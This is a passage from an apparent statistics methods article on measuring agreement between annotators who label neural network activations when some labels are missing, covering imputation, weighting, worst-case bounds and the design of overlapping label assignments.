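After more rounds, the estimates settle at half wings and half heads, with A and C always right and B calling half the heads "wing". The predicted agreement between B and C is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Their observed agreement is 0.50, but this is based on only activations 2 and 4, the two that both labelled. The model also uses B's labels on activations 1 and 6, which can be compared with A's.

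Activation 5 contributes less because its single label can't show whether C is accurate. The label mainly affects the estimate of how common wings are. Without it, the predicted agreement would be 0.70. Single labels help most when the mix of categories is uncertain. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the 33 features with two or three labels would therefore still supply most of the information about how the experts differ.

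Six activations are too few to conclude that A and C never make mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fraction to every count, which keeps the estimated error rates above 0. In their study, crowd workers chose the meanings of words in sentences, and up to 25 people labelled each item.

The model also needs at least three annotators. Two annotators and two categories give a table with four cells and three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the prevalence, and two error rates for each annotator. Many combinations of accuracy and prevalence would fit the table equally well, so the 100 activations labelled by A and B in the first section are not enough to fit this model.

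### When there is no true label

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues write in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) that AI researchers have recognised for over twenty years that it is an idealisation to assume a piece of language has a single correct interpretation. A feature may likewise fit more than one name, such as "plural nouns" and "mathematical objects".

An error table can handle some differences of this kind. If C always writes "nose" where others write "beak", the table records the habit, and C's labels remain informative. But the predicted agreement will be low, even though C sees the same thing as everyone else.

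The model mispredicts agreement when groups of annotators share habits. Suppose A and B work in one laboratory and always agree with each other, while C and D work in another and also always agree with each other. Labels from different laboratories match half the time, as they would by chance with two equally common categories. If the model has only two hidden categories, its best fit takes one laboratory's labels as the truth. It then treats the other laboratory's annotators as independent guessers and predicts that they agree with each other half the time, when they always do.

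Researchers can detect this by comparing predicted with observed agreement for every pair of annotators who labelled enough of the same activations. If the model is badly wrong for those pairs, it probably can't be trusted for the blanks. The probabilities it assigns to categories won't reveal the problem, since in this example it would give the "true" label a probability close to 1.

### Graded ratings

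When annotators rate how interpretable an activation is from 0 to 100, researchers can avoid assuming a true category. The usual model splits each rating into an overall average, an effect of the activation, an effect of the annotator, and a residual:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The activation effect is large for activations that most people find clear, and the annotator effect is large for people who rate everything generously. The residual covers everything else, including an annotator's difficulty with one activation. Every rating helps to estimate these effects, even if no one else rated the same activation, as long as annotators have enough other activations in common to separate the effects.

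The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variance that comes from the activations. It has two main versions:

ICC for agreement = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ)

ICC for consistency = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ)

If the variances are 300 for activations, 60 for annotators and 140 for the residual, the ICC for agreement is 300/500 = 0.60 and the ICC for consistency is 300/440 = 0.68. The ICC for agreement suits a study that keeps every feature rated above 70, because a generous annotator would rate more features above that cutoff. The ICC for consistency suits a study that only ranks features, if the same people rate all of them.

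The same variances predict how far apart two annotators' ratings would be on an activation they did not both rate. The difference between their ratings has a variance of 2 × (60 + 140) = 400 and so a standard deviation of 20 points. That standard deviation is often easier to interpret than an ICC.

### Three ways to estimate the variances

Standard software calculates intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) with analysis of variance (ANOVA), which can't separate annotator effects from the residual when different people rate different activations. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) compares three alternatives using simulated ratings.

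Maximum likelihood with random effects treats both the raters and the people or things they rate as draws from normal distributions. It finds the variances that make the observed ratings most probable. The Bayesian method uses the same model but adds prior assumptions about the variances and estimates them by repeated sampling. The common-factor method treats each rater as a separate variable with its own average, so it has more parameters to estimate from the same ratings.

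The simulated studies had 30 or 200 subjects (the equivalent of activations) and a pool of 3, 5 or 10 raters. Two or three randomly chosen raters rated each subject, which left between 0% and 80% of the cells in the subject-by-rater table blank. Ten Hove and colleagues also varied the rater and residual variances, for a total of 48 conditions, and generated 1,000 datasets for each.

| Method | Accuracy of the ICCs | Time per dataset |
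|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random effects | Accurate in all conditions | A few seconds |
| Bayesian | Agreement too low with 30 subjects | About a minute |
| Maximum likelihood, common factor | Consistency too high with 80% blank | Seconds to several hours |
| ANOVA, for comparison | Consistency always too low | Not reported |

ten Hove and colleagues preferred maximum likelihood with random effects. It had the least bias, gave the most accurate standard errors, and produced an answer for nearly every dataset. The common-factor method gave confidence intervals for agreement that missed the true value far too often. Even the preferred method's intervals were sometimes too narrow, since three to ten raters reveal little about how much raters in general differ.

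They then applied it to real ratings of 29 student clinicians. Two of six raters assessed each student, so two-thirds of the possible ratings were missing. The ICC was 0.72 for agreement (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90) and 0.82 for consistency. Averaging each student's two scores raises the ICC for agreement to 0.83. The ICC for ranking students by those averages is 0.85, which includes a reduction because different students had different raters. The same reduction would apply to a ranking of features by average rating if each feature had a different pair of annotators.

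The simulation used continuous ratings. An earlier version, *Estimating Interrater Reliability from Incomplete Data*, also tested yes-or-no ratings and found the Bayesian method more accurate for those, though slow. The 2025 recommendation may therefore not apply to a study in which people rate only whether each feature is interpretable. A later section covers research that used Bayesian models to combine people's ratings of neuron explanations.

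### Filling the blanks several times

Multiple imputation lets a researcher include activations labelled by one person when calculating Cohen's kappa. Software fills in each missing label at random, using probabilities from a statistical model, and repeats this to make several complete tables. The researcher calculates kappa for each table and averages the results. The differences between tables show how uncertain the guesses are, and this information would be lost if the researcher treated the guesses in a single table as real data.

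For example, five filled-in versions of the table of 100 activations might give kappas of 0.66, 0.75, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.70, which average 0.71. The variance between these results is 0.0018, and kappa's sampling variance with 100 complete activations would be about 0.0049. Rubin's rule for m tables multiplies the variance between results by (1 + 1/m) and adds the sampling variance. The total is 0.0070, which gives a standard error of 0.084.

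With two annotators and no other information, multiple imputation gives almost the same kappa and standard error as deleting the incomplete activations. The software can estimate how A's labels relate to B's only from the 70 activations that both labelled, and it applies that relationship to the other 30. Multiple imputation can add more if the researcher has recorded something else that predicts both which labels are missing and what the labels are, such as activation strength.

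de Raadt (2020), in *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, tested this in simulations, using the eight starting tables from the 2019 study of kappa. One method predicted missing labels by multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each category from the other rater's label and any recorded variables. Two versions of "hot deck" imputation copied a label from a similar unit. Each method filled the blanks five times, and de Raadt ran 5,000 simulations per condition.

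The table gives the average error for one starting table with a true kappa of 0.80 and two equally common categories, when about 30% of labels could go missing.

| What blanks depend on | Deletion | Regression | Hot deck, exact match | Hot deck, weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.001 | −0.022 | −0.008 | +0.003 |
| The label itself (first category only) | −0.010 | −0.002 | −0.005 | +0.007 |
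| A recorded group | +0.028 | +0.003 | −0.217 | −0.272 |

Hot deck methods are unsuitable, given their results, if the chance that a label is missing depends on a recorded variable. De Raadt found that regression and deletion performed about equally well overall.

Regression should have beaten deletion in the last row because it included each unit's group. Half the units belonged to a group with perfect agreement and few blanks, and the other half to a group with a kappa of about 0.60 and more blanks. Regression's error of 0.003 probably combines two errors that nearly cancel, the −0.022 it makes even with random blanks and an error of about +0.025 that it shares with deletion. In a table with three categories, regression is off by only −0.004 with random blanks, and in the group condition its error is +0.023 and deletion's is +0.028.

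The likely explanation is that the regression treated the group and the other annotator's label as separate predictors. Such a model allows "wing" to be more common in one group, but it assumes that the two annotators' labels are equally closely related in both groups, which was not true here. A researcher who expects agreement to vary with activation strength should fill in the missing labels separately within each strength band, or include an interaction between strength and the other annotator's label.

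The error for deletion in the last row also looks too small for the blank rates de Raadt describes, as it did in the later simulation of weighted kappa.

### Predicting one annotator's missing labels

Some researchers train software to predict how a particular person would have labelled an item. Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, did this for six collections of texts that people had rated for qualities such as politeness. They used two methods from recommender systems, which predict a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, and a neural network that takes the text as input. They hid 5% of the labels to test the predictions.

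Root-mean-square errors ranged from 0.90 to 1.14 points on a five-point sentiment scale, depending on the method, and from 3.7 to 4.4 points on a 25-point politeness scale. An error of one point on a five-point scale is large if the aim is to tell whether two people agree.

Filling the tables also made annotators look more alike. With one of the recommender methods, the variance among labels for the same text fell in every collection. In the sentiment data, the share of labels that differed from the majority fell by about 11 percentage points, although it rose in two other collections.

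Filling in missing labels with best guesses can inflate agreement, partly because best guesses vary less than real labels. If two annotators would each call an activation "wing" with a probability of 0.8, independently of each other, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A program that fills in the likeliest label for both would choose "wing" each time, raising the agreement to 100%. Drawing each label at random from the predicted probabilities avoids that error.

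Separate draws can cause the opposite error if the two annotators' labels are related. In the example of 100 activations, A and B agreed on 86% of those they both labelled. For an activation with no labels, a program might give each person a 50% chance of "wing", and two independent draws would match only half the time. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marformer*, describe a solution. Their neural network can predict any label from any set of other labels, so a researcher can predict A's label first and then predict B's as if A's were known. The predicted agreement is

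Σₗ P(A = l) × P(B = l, given A = l)

which would be about 0.86 here.

Predictions are least accurate for the annotators who disagree most with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 collections of rated texts, measuring error as the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range. This error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in an annotator's disagreement with others (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a 100-point scale, an increase of one standard deviation would raise a typical error of 25 points to about 30.

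The number of labels an annotator had given made no detectable difference. This is encouraging for label tables with many blanks, but the study compared different people rather than removing labels from the same person. The extra error for dissenters matters more for measuring agreement, because their labels affect the score most.

Language models can also predict a person's labels from examples of that person's earlier ones. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition on this task, and one team showed a model as many of the annotator's past labels as possible before asking for the next. Another entry, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), reports that models reproduced individual habits. One annotator often chose 0 on a scale from −5 to 5, and the models often predicted 0 for that person. They never predicted 0 for two other annotators who rarely chose it. This exaggerates the differences between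 annotators, so predicted labels can lower agreement as well as raise it.

A language model without a person's past labels is more likely to resemble the consensus. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models generally agreed more with the majority label than with individual people, with Krippendorff's alpha 0.08 higher on average. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) attributes models' tendency towards majority labels to their training. Using such a model's answers to fill in several annotators' missing labels would therefore artificially increase agreement. Showing annotators the answers as suggestions has a similar effect, since *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) notes that measured agreement rises when several people receive the same suggestions.

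Researchers should keep predicted labels separate from real ones and not count them as extra data. *L2CU* (2026), for example, groups annotators with similar habits, estimates an error table for each group, and draws new labels from these tables to train other software. The new labels may be useful for training, but agreement calculated from them would only reflect what the error tables already imply, and adding a thousand such labels would make the confidence interval misleadingly narrow.

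### When the blanks are ignorable

All these methods normally leave out the reasons for the blanks. Statisticians call the blanks ignorable when this does no harm. The main condition is

P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis, X) = P(R | Y_obs, X)

R is the pattern of blanks, Y_obs the labels that annotators gave, Y_mis the labels that the blank cells would have held, and X any other information in the model. This condition is Rubin's "missing at random", except that the blanks may depend only on what the model contains. Recording activation strength in a spreadsheet doesn't help if the model leaves it out.

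Random assignment satisfies the condition, so ten Hove and colleagues could ignore the blanks in their simulation. Singh and colleagues rely on the stricter condition that labels are missing completely at random, because they hide some of the observed labels and train their network on those. In the study by Kim and colleagues, software chose the features, so a model would need to include whatever guided that choice.

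When annotators skip hard activations, the condition usually fails. In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard activations, five annotators each label 95% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. If wings and heads are equally common, fitting the Dawid–Skene model to the expected labels gives each annotator an accuracy of 89% and a predicted agreement of 0.80, whereas the true agreement is 0.74. The model does no better than an average that weights activations by their number of labels, because it doesn't distinguish easy activations from hard ones. If the researcher had recorded which activations were hard, fitting the model to each kind separately would give about the right agreement.

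For an ICC, the error can go the other way. Suppose annotators skip the activations they would have rated lowest, and this reduces the activation variance in the earlier example from 300 to 150. If the other variances stay the same, the ICC for agreement falls from 0.60 to 0.43, although annotators still differ by as many points as before.

### Models that include skipping

If blanks aren't ignorable, the researcher can model them together with the labels. The simplest way is to add "skip" as a possible response in each annotator's error table. For activations whose true label is "wing", an annotator's row might be 60% "wing", 10% "head" and 30% "skip". The table should count only activations that the annotator saw. To predict what the annotator would have written if skipping weren't allowed, the researcher removes the skips and rescales the rest to 86% "wing" and 14% "head".

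This treats two skips only as evidence about what the activation shows, whereas treating blanks as a category in kappa counts them as agreement. In the earlier example where each annotator skips half the heads, the expanded model describes the process correctly. With at least three annotators and enough activations, it would recover the true kappa of 0.53, while deletion gives 0.28.

A third hidden category, "unclear", could represent activations that are hard to label. Annotators would often skip these and otherwise label them "wing" or "head" almost at random. An activation with three skips and two conflicting labels would probably belong to this category, and the model would then predict low agreement for its blanks. In the example with five annotators, this could lower the estimate from 0.80 to about 0.74.

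The expanded model still assumes that, within each hidden category, skipping is unrelated to the label the annotator would have given. If an annotator skips a true wing mainly when about to call it a head, the rescaled row will make that annotator look too accurate. Researchers can't tell from the label table whether this is happening, and can find out only by asking annotators to label some of the activations they skipped. Weighting for skipping, which the next section covers, has the same limitation.

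## Correcting for skipping: weights, follow-up labels and worst-case bounds

When annotators skip the activations they would have disagreed about, labelling more activations in the same way doesn't help. The economist Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that a larger sample has more missing labels as well as more labels, so only better data can solve the problem. A researcher can reweight the existing labels, collect some of the missing ones, or calculate how much the missing ones could change the score. Reweighting takes the least work but needs the strongest assumption, while the calculation needs no assumption about the missing labels.

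### Counting hard activations more heavily

Inverse probability weighting gives each activation that both annotators labelled a weight proportional to one divided by its chance of being labelled by both. In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard activations, both annotators label 90.25% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, so each hard activation that both labelled counts as four.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
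|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly labelled | 54.15 | 10 | 64.15 |
| Weight of each | 1.108 | 4 | |
| Weighted number | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Weighted matches | 54 | 20 | 74 |

The weighted agreement is 0.74, which matches the true figure, whereas the unweighted agreement was 0.84. For kappa, the researcher weights every cell of the table before calculating observed and chance agreement. If wings and heads are equally common, this gives the true kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.68 from deletion. Weighting makes the estimates less precise because ten hard activations now carry 40% of the weight. The standard error of the agreement rises from about 0.05 to 0.07.

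The weights are most reliable when the researcher decided who would label what. Medical researchers do this when they give every specimen a standard test but only some a second one. *Correct for Verification Bias in Diagnostic Accuracy & Agreement* (Katki and Edelstein, 2024) provides software for this case, with data on two chlamydia tests. All 827 specimens that were positive on the standard test have a second result, but only 402 of the 4,998 negative ones do, so each of those 402 gets a weight of about 12.4.

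| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| Kappa | 0.940 | 0.930 |
| Positive on both tests, as a share of positive on either | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The bottom row changes most because six specimens were negative on the standard test and positive on the second, and after weighting they represent about 75 specimens. A labelling study could use the same method if A labelled everything and B labelled all the activations in A's rare categories, plus a random sample of the others. The software drops any specimen without a standard result, so it doesn't suit a table in which both annotators skipped some activations.

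Weights correct only for the selection they are based on. Baccini and colleagues weighted kappa by each article's chance of entering the Italian samples. Those samples contained roughly 10% of the articles in every field, so the weights were nearly equal. The weights could not correct for dropping the inconclusive articles, because they did not include the chance that an article would get a citation score.

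When annotators decide for themselves what to skip, the researcher has to estimate the probability that each activation was labelled, usually by logistic regression on recorded variables such as layer and activation strength. *Awareness and utilization of genetic testing among Hispanic and Latino adults* accounts for several stages of selection by multiplying the inverse probabilities of joining a health study, taking part in a follow-up survey, and answering at least one relevant question. For activations, the researcher would multiply the probability that both annotators received an activation by the probability that both labelled it once they had it. Estimating the second probability directly is safer than multiplying the two annotators' coverage rates, because annotators often skip the same activations.

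### When weighting fails

If nobody recorded which activations were hard, every activation gets the same weight and the score stays at 0.84. The researcher could use activation strength as an imperfect substitute for that record. If 80% of the easy activations are strong and 80% of the hard ones are weak, weighting by strength lowers the score only to 0.82, because the weak activations that both people labelled are mostly easy.

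Estimates can also become unstable when some activations have a very small chance of being labelled. If annotators jointly labelled only 5% of the hard activations, that would leave about two hard activations, each counting 20 times. The estimated agreement would be 0.54, 0.74 or 0.94, depending on whether the labels matched on neither, one or both. *Comment* (2007), a discussion article in the journal *Statistical Science*, warns that estimates can become skewed and highly variable when the weights vary this much, and that filling in the missing values with a model may then be preferable.

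If annotators never jointly labelled a hard activation, its weight would be one divided by zero. Weighting only the easy ones gives an agreement of 0.90, but this leaves out the 40 hard ones. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), a paper on predicting the results of one decision rule from data collected under another, suggests weighting the cases that had some chance of being observed and using the lowest and highest possible values for the rest. Here that gives an overall agreement between 0.54 and 0.94.

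Some laboratories create this problem by asking for a second label only when the first looks doubtful. Manathunga, Janssen and colleagues (2026) studied the medical equivalent, in which clinics repeat a blood test or similar measurement only if the first result is in a certain range. They show that this biases simple estimates of measurement error, and that a Bayesian model can correct the bias. The model has to extrapolate to results that nobody repeats, so its estimates depend on assumptions about the errors in those results.

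### Asking for some of the missing labels

With follow-up sampling, the researcher doesn't need to know why annotators skipped. After the main labelling, the researcher draws a random sample of the activations that lack a label from one or both annotators, and asks whoever skipped them for a best guess. The overall agreement is then

(share jointly labelled × agreement on those) + (share not jointly labelled × agreement in the follow-up sample)

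In the example, about 36 of the 100 activations are not jointly labelled. Thirty of those are hard and six are easy, so the annotators would agree on about 57% of them. Estimated agreement across all 100 activations is 0.64 × 0.84 + 0.36 × 0.57 = 0.74.

The sample can be fairly small. In a study of 1,000 activations with the same pattern of skipping, if the researcher collected guesses for a random 60 of the 360 incomplete ones, the margin of error for overall agreement would be about five percentage points. The researcher can also sample some kinds of activation more heavily, such as those both people skipped, and then weight the results by the known sampling rates. *Non-inferiority and superiority tests for partially matched data* (2013) presents a stratified sampling procedure like this for choosing which subjects should receive a second medical test.

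Language models can make a small sample more informative. In prediction-powered inference, software predicts the answer for every item, and the researcher corrects the predictions using true answers on a subset of items. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) points out that this subset must be random. The follow-up sample can therefore be used for the correction, but the labels that annotators chose to give cannot.

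The main doubt about follow-up sampling is whether a forced guess measures the same thing as a free label. Moons and Vandervieren note that raters who lack some categories have to classify some items differently than they otherwise would. Removing the option to skip could have the same effect. Two annotators who both write "wing" whenever they are unsure will match without having seen the same thing. Annotators who resent the request and pick at random will match less often than if they had tried.

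The timing of the guesses also matters. By the end of a session, annotators have seen every activation and may recognise something that puzzled them earlier. Asking right after each skip avoids this, but annotators would soon learn that skipping brings extra work, and might skip less. It is better to ask at the end and mix in some activations that each person labelled freely. If people often change those labels too, the guesses reflect general inconsistency more than the difficulty of the skipped activations. The researcher should also keep the guesses in a separate column, with the annotator's confidence, so that readers can see the agreement with and without the guesses.

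Some annotators will refuse to guess. If they refuse for a tenth of the follow-up sample, the missing answers can change the overall agreement by at most 3.6 percentage points, compared with 36 without the follow-up.

### How far the blanks could move the score

Worst-case bounds give the lowest and highest agreement that the observed labels allow. In the first section's example of 100 activations, the annotators matched on 60, differed on 10, and left 30 without two labels. Agreement over the whole set would be 0.60 if they had disagreed on all 30 and 0.90 if they had agreed on all of them. Manski's general rule is that the width of the bounds equals the share of missing outcomes.

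In the bird study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, the lower bound for activations that at least one annotator named is 0.62, the product of agreement and the Jaccard index. Adding the 21% that only one annotator named gives an upper bound of 0.83. If annotators labelled about 70% of all the significant activations, the bounds for the full set are roughly 0.48 and 0.86.

These bounds treat the 100 activations as the whole population. Jiang and Ding (2016) describe a standard way to allow for sampling error in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*. When the bounds are far apart, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.645 standard errors beyond each bound, rather than the usual 1.96, because the true value can't be close to both. In the example, this interval runs from 0.52 to 0.95.

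Bounds on kappa are much wider, because the blanks affect both observed and chance agreement. In the example, filling in the missing labels in every possible way gives kappas from 0.20 to 0.80. *The Impossibility of Testing for Dependence Using Kendall's τ Under Missing Data* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which worst-case bounds on a rank correlation are useless for testing whether two variables are related. The bounds on kappa here exclude zero, but bounds on plain agreement are easier to interpret.

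The statistician William Cochran considered this approach for surveys in the 1950s but abandoned it because the bounds were often too wide to be useful. Manski replies that wide bounds show how much of a precise result comes from the assumptions rather than the data. He thinks the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Both points have some force for label tables. A range of 0.60 to 0.90 will not settle whether a vocabulary works, but a reader who sees only 0.857 would not know that it depends on 30 unexamined activations.

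### Narrowing the bounds

Researchers can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions they are prepared to defend. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the bounds. Suppose a server fault explains the blanks on ten of the 30 incomplete activations in the main example.

| Assumption added at each step | Agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 to 0.90 |
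| The server fault was unrelated to agreement | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| On the other 20, annotators would agree no more often than on those both labelled | 0.67 to 0.86 |
| On the other 20, they would agree at least half the time, as by chance | 0.78 to 0.86 |

The second row uses a method that Jiang and Ding developed for a survey of HIV in rural Malawi. Many people had no test result, and the survey recorded why. Jiang and Ding treated some reasons, such as a lost result or a move, as unrelated to infection, and others, such as refusal or a stay in hospital, as possibly related. In most groups, this made the bounds less than half as wide. For women in the northern region in 2006, they narrowed from 4.7–23.7% to 5.8–6.7%. They narrowed least for men in the south in 2004, from 4.5–17.2% to 5.4–12.9%.

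Sorting the reasons takes judgement. Temporary absence, for example, might be related to HIV. Jiang and Ding recommend moving reasons from one class to the other and recalculating the bounds each time. In a labelling study, "ran out of time" is the reason to check first, because it is harmless only if the activations appeared in random order.

The third row of the table relies on the evidence that people tend to skip what they find hard. The fourth row is less secure than it looks, because two annotators can agree less often than chance. If A habitually calls the edge of a wing "wing" and B calls it "body", this will happen on the activations that are hard to label because of that edge.

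A measurement that exists for every activation, including the skipped ones, can also help correct for skipping. Chen and colleagues had language models assess customer-service conversations, including those where the customer left no rating. They assumed that, among customers with the same true opinion, the model's assessment is unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. The assessments can be inaccurate as long as this holds. In tests on real conversations, using them narrowed the bounds on the average rating by about 89%.

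Suppose a language model rates highlights as clear or unclear, and among the 70 jointly labelled activations it rates 90% of the matches and 40% of the mismatches as clear. If it rates 18 of the other 30 as clear, the share x that would have matched must satisfy 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.6. That gives x = 0.4 and an overall agreement of 0.72. This assumes that the 90% and 40% rates also hold for the other 30, which is doubtful for activations. A blurry highlight is more likely to be skipped and less likely to be rated clear, even if both annotators would have named it correctly. In that case 0.72 is too low. Chen and colleagues could check their assumption because they had the actual ratings, but a researcher with activations would need follow-up labels to do the same.

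### Reporting what would overturn the conclusion

Often a reader only wants to know whether the blanks could change a study's conclusion. The researcher can answer by calculating how much disagreement on the incomplete activations would change it. Suppose a study concludes that agreement is at least 0.80. In the main example, this is false if the annotators would have disagreed on more than ten of the 30 incomplete activations. They disagreed on only one in seven of the activations that both labelled, so their rate of disagreement on the incomplete ones would have to be more than twice as high to overturn the conclusion.

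The same calculation applies to comparisons. In the earlier example of two networks, X scored 0.84 with many blanks and Y scored 0.80 with none. X is really ahead only if annotators would have matched on at least 73% of its incomplete activations. If they matched on only 57% in a follow-up sample, the ranking would reverse.

Studies of medical software already report similar figures. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* counts ChatGPT's inconclusive answers as errors in its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with only the conclusive ones. For activations, the equivalent figures would be the lower bound and the score on jointly labelled activations. A report can add the tipping point in one more sentence.

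### Does agreement exist for an activation nobody can name?

All of these corrections estimate how often annotators would agree if they labelled everything, which may not be a meaningful quantity for highlights that show nothing recognisable. Similarly, in the Malawi survey, Jiang and Ding define HIV prevalence only for people who were alive, and treat the status of those who had died as undefined rather than missing. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether two people would give the same name to a patch of noise, and forcing them to guess produces labels that don't measure anything.

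Several labelling studies take this position for part of their data. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators first decided whether a text was stigmatising and then what kind of stigma it showed. Exact agreement on the kind was 0.61 with "no stigma" included as a category, and 0.51 on the 19 texts that every annotator found stigmatising. AC1, a chance-corrected coefficient, rose from 0.54 to 0.67. The scores that include "no stigma" also measure agreement on whether a text is stigmatising, so neither set is a corrected form of the other.

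The opposite view is that unnamed activations should count, because the network used them whether or not anyone could name them. If a study claims that people explain a network's decisions consistently, the unnamed activations are part of what those people failed to explain. Manski criticises researchers who replace the question they care about with one they can answer precisely, and quotes the statistician John Tukey: "Far better an approximate answer to the right question". Restricting the analysis to activations that both annotators named can be such a replacement. It also makes the target depend on who the annotators were, since a more experienced pair would name more activations.

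*IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about persuasion and manipulation in teenagers' conversations, shows how much the restriction can hide. Annotators judged whether the person being influenced complied, with a kappa of 0.914, which would usually indicate strong agreement. But this figure excludes the texts they marked "hard to assess", an answer they gave often. The dataset's documentation separates these answers from blanks that the instructions required, such as when an annotator said there was no influence and so skipped the questions about its effects.

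The choice between the two views depends partly on why each cell is blank. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that scoring a missing decision as "no" records an observation that nobody made. Agreement on an activation is still worth estimating if an annotator ran out of time, but if both annotators marked it as noise, they have already agreed that it can't be named.

Suppose both annotators in the main example marked the same ten activations as noise. Excluding those activations leaves 90 and gives bounds of 0.67 and 0.89, the same as when a server fault lost ten activations. But the bounds now describe only the 90 activations that at least one person could name, rather than all 100 as they did after the server fault, so the researcher has to report the other ten separately. Two annotators' failure to name an activation is weak evidence that nobody could, so it is worth showing those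 ten to a third person before removing them.

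## Assigning activations to annotators so that labels overlap

The corrections in the last section are meant to undo the effects of annotators choosing which activations to skip. If we assign activations to annotators at random, the blanks this assignment creates need no correction.

In the earlier example of 60 easy and 40 hard activations, two annotators might have time to label only 50 each. If the researcher draws each person's 50 at random, they will share about 25, with about 15 easy and 10 hard. This is the same mix as in the full set, so their expected agreement is the true 0.74. If each person instead picks the 50 that look easiest, nearly all the shared activations will be easy, and the score will be close to 0.90.

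Choosing at random which activations each annotator leaves unlabelled doesn't distort agreement on average, but a single draw still can. The 25 shared activations could easily include as few as six hard ones, which would move the expected agreement to 0.80, or as many as 14, which would move it to 0.68. Drawing separately within each band of activation strength reduces this variation if strength is related to difficulty.

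Random assignment also doesn't stop annotators from skipping activations in their batch. Replacing each skipped activation with a new one keeps the number of labels up, but it makes the labelled set easier to label than the full set.

### Dividing 120 labels among six people

Suppose a network has 60 significant activations and six annotators have time to label 20 each. The simplest design has everyone label the same 20 activations and leaves out the other 40. With a shared core, everyone labels the same 12, and each person also labels eight that nobody else labels, which covers all 60. In a balanced incomplete design, each activation is labelled by the same number of people, here two, and every pair of people shares the same number of activations.

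To set up the balanced design, the researcher shuffles the 60 activations and lists the 15 possible pairs of annotators. The first four activations go to Ana and Ben, the next four to Ana and Carla, and so on. Each person belongs to five pairs and therefore receives 20 activations. Drawing 20 activations for each person independently would be simpler, but would leave about 21 of the 60 with one label or none.

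| Design | Activations labelled | Shared by each pair | Margin for overall agreement | Margin for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labels the same 20 | 20 | 20 | ±0.11 | ±0.19 |
| Core of 12, plus 8 each | 60 | 12 | ±0.14 | ±0.25 |
| Two people per activation | 60 | 4 | ±0.11 | ±0.43 |

The margins are approximate 95% margins of error for the same mix of easy and hard activations. They assume two categories, equally good annotators and no skipped activations.

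The balanced design gives a usable overall score, because all 60 activations contribute a pair of labels. Its scores for individual pairs of annotators are almost useless, because each pair shares only four activations and can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If every pair truly agreed 75% of the time, about five of the 15 pairs would score 1 and about four would score 0.5 or less. A researcher looking for an unusual annotator can instead combine each person's five pairs, which compares that person with the others on 20 activations, with a margin of error of about ±0.19.

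Labelling 20 activations six times gives about the same overall precision here as labelling 60 twice. Six labels per activation give a lot of information about each one labelled, but none about those left out. The choice depends mainly on whether the researcher wants to compare annotators or cover more of the network.

With N activations, K annotators and r labels per activation, the number of activations that each pair shares in a balanced design is

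N × r(r − 1) / (K(K − 1))

With r = 2, this gives 60 × 2/30 = 4 shared activations per pair. Adding a third label per activation increases the labelling work by half and triples the overlap to 12. Giving each pair 50 shared activations would take 1,500 labels at two per activation, or 750 at three.

Assigning a third annotator to each activation also reduces the overlap lost to skipping. If annotators skip 5% of the easy activations and half of the hard ones, as in the earlier examples, only about 38 of the 60 activations keep both labels, and six of those are hard. With three annotators per activation, about 48 would have at least two labels, including 12 hard ones.

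A shared core works well when researchers need a label for every activation and want to check agreement on a sample. They should draw the core at random, because annotators will agree more on showcase examples than on typical ones. They should also scatter it through each annotator's list. If the core comes first, the score measures agreement among annotators who are still learning the task, and if it comes last, slow annotators may never reach it.

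Fixed teams are best avoided. If Ana and Ben label one batch, Carla and Dan another, and Eva and Finn a third, the members of each team share 20 activations, but 12 of the 15 possible pairs of annotators share none. A low score for one team could mean that its members disagree unusually often or that its batch was hard. The statistical models described earlier can't distinguish between these explanations because the teams have no activations in common.

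### Studies that give each feature to one person

The 2024 studies of sparse autoencoders used human ratings mainly to compare types of autoencoder, and assigned features to raters for that purpose. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, five raters judged a total of 150 features, which implies that no two raters judged the same feature. A second test, on a larger language model, divided 192 features among seven raters in the same way. We therefore cannot calculate agreement between raters, even with the full set of ratings.

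The design does suit its intended comparison, because the researchers could compare each rater's own scores for the new and the standard autoencoder. A lenient rater raises both scores without changing the difference between them. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, and found that the new autoencoder scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. They concluded that its features were at least comparable to those of the standard autoencoder.

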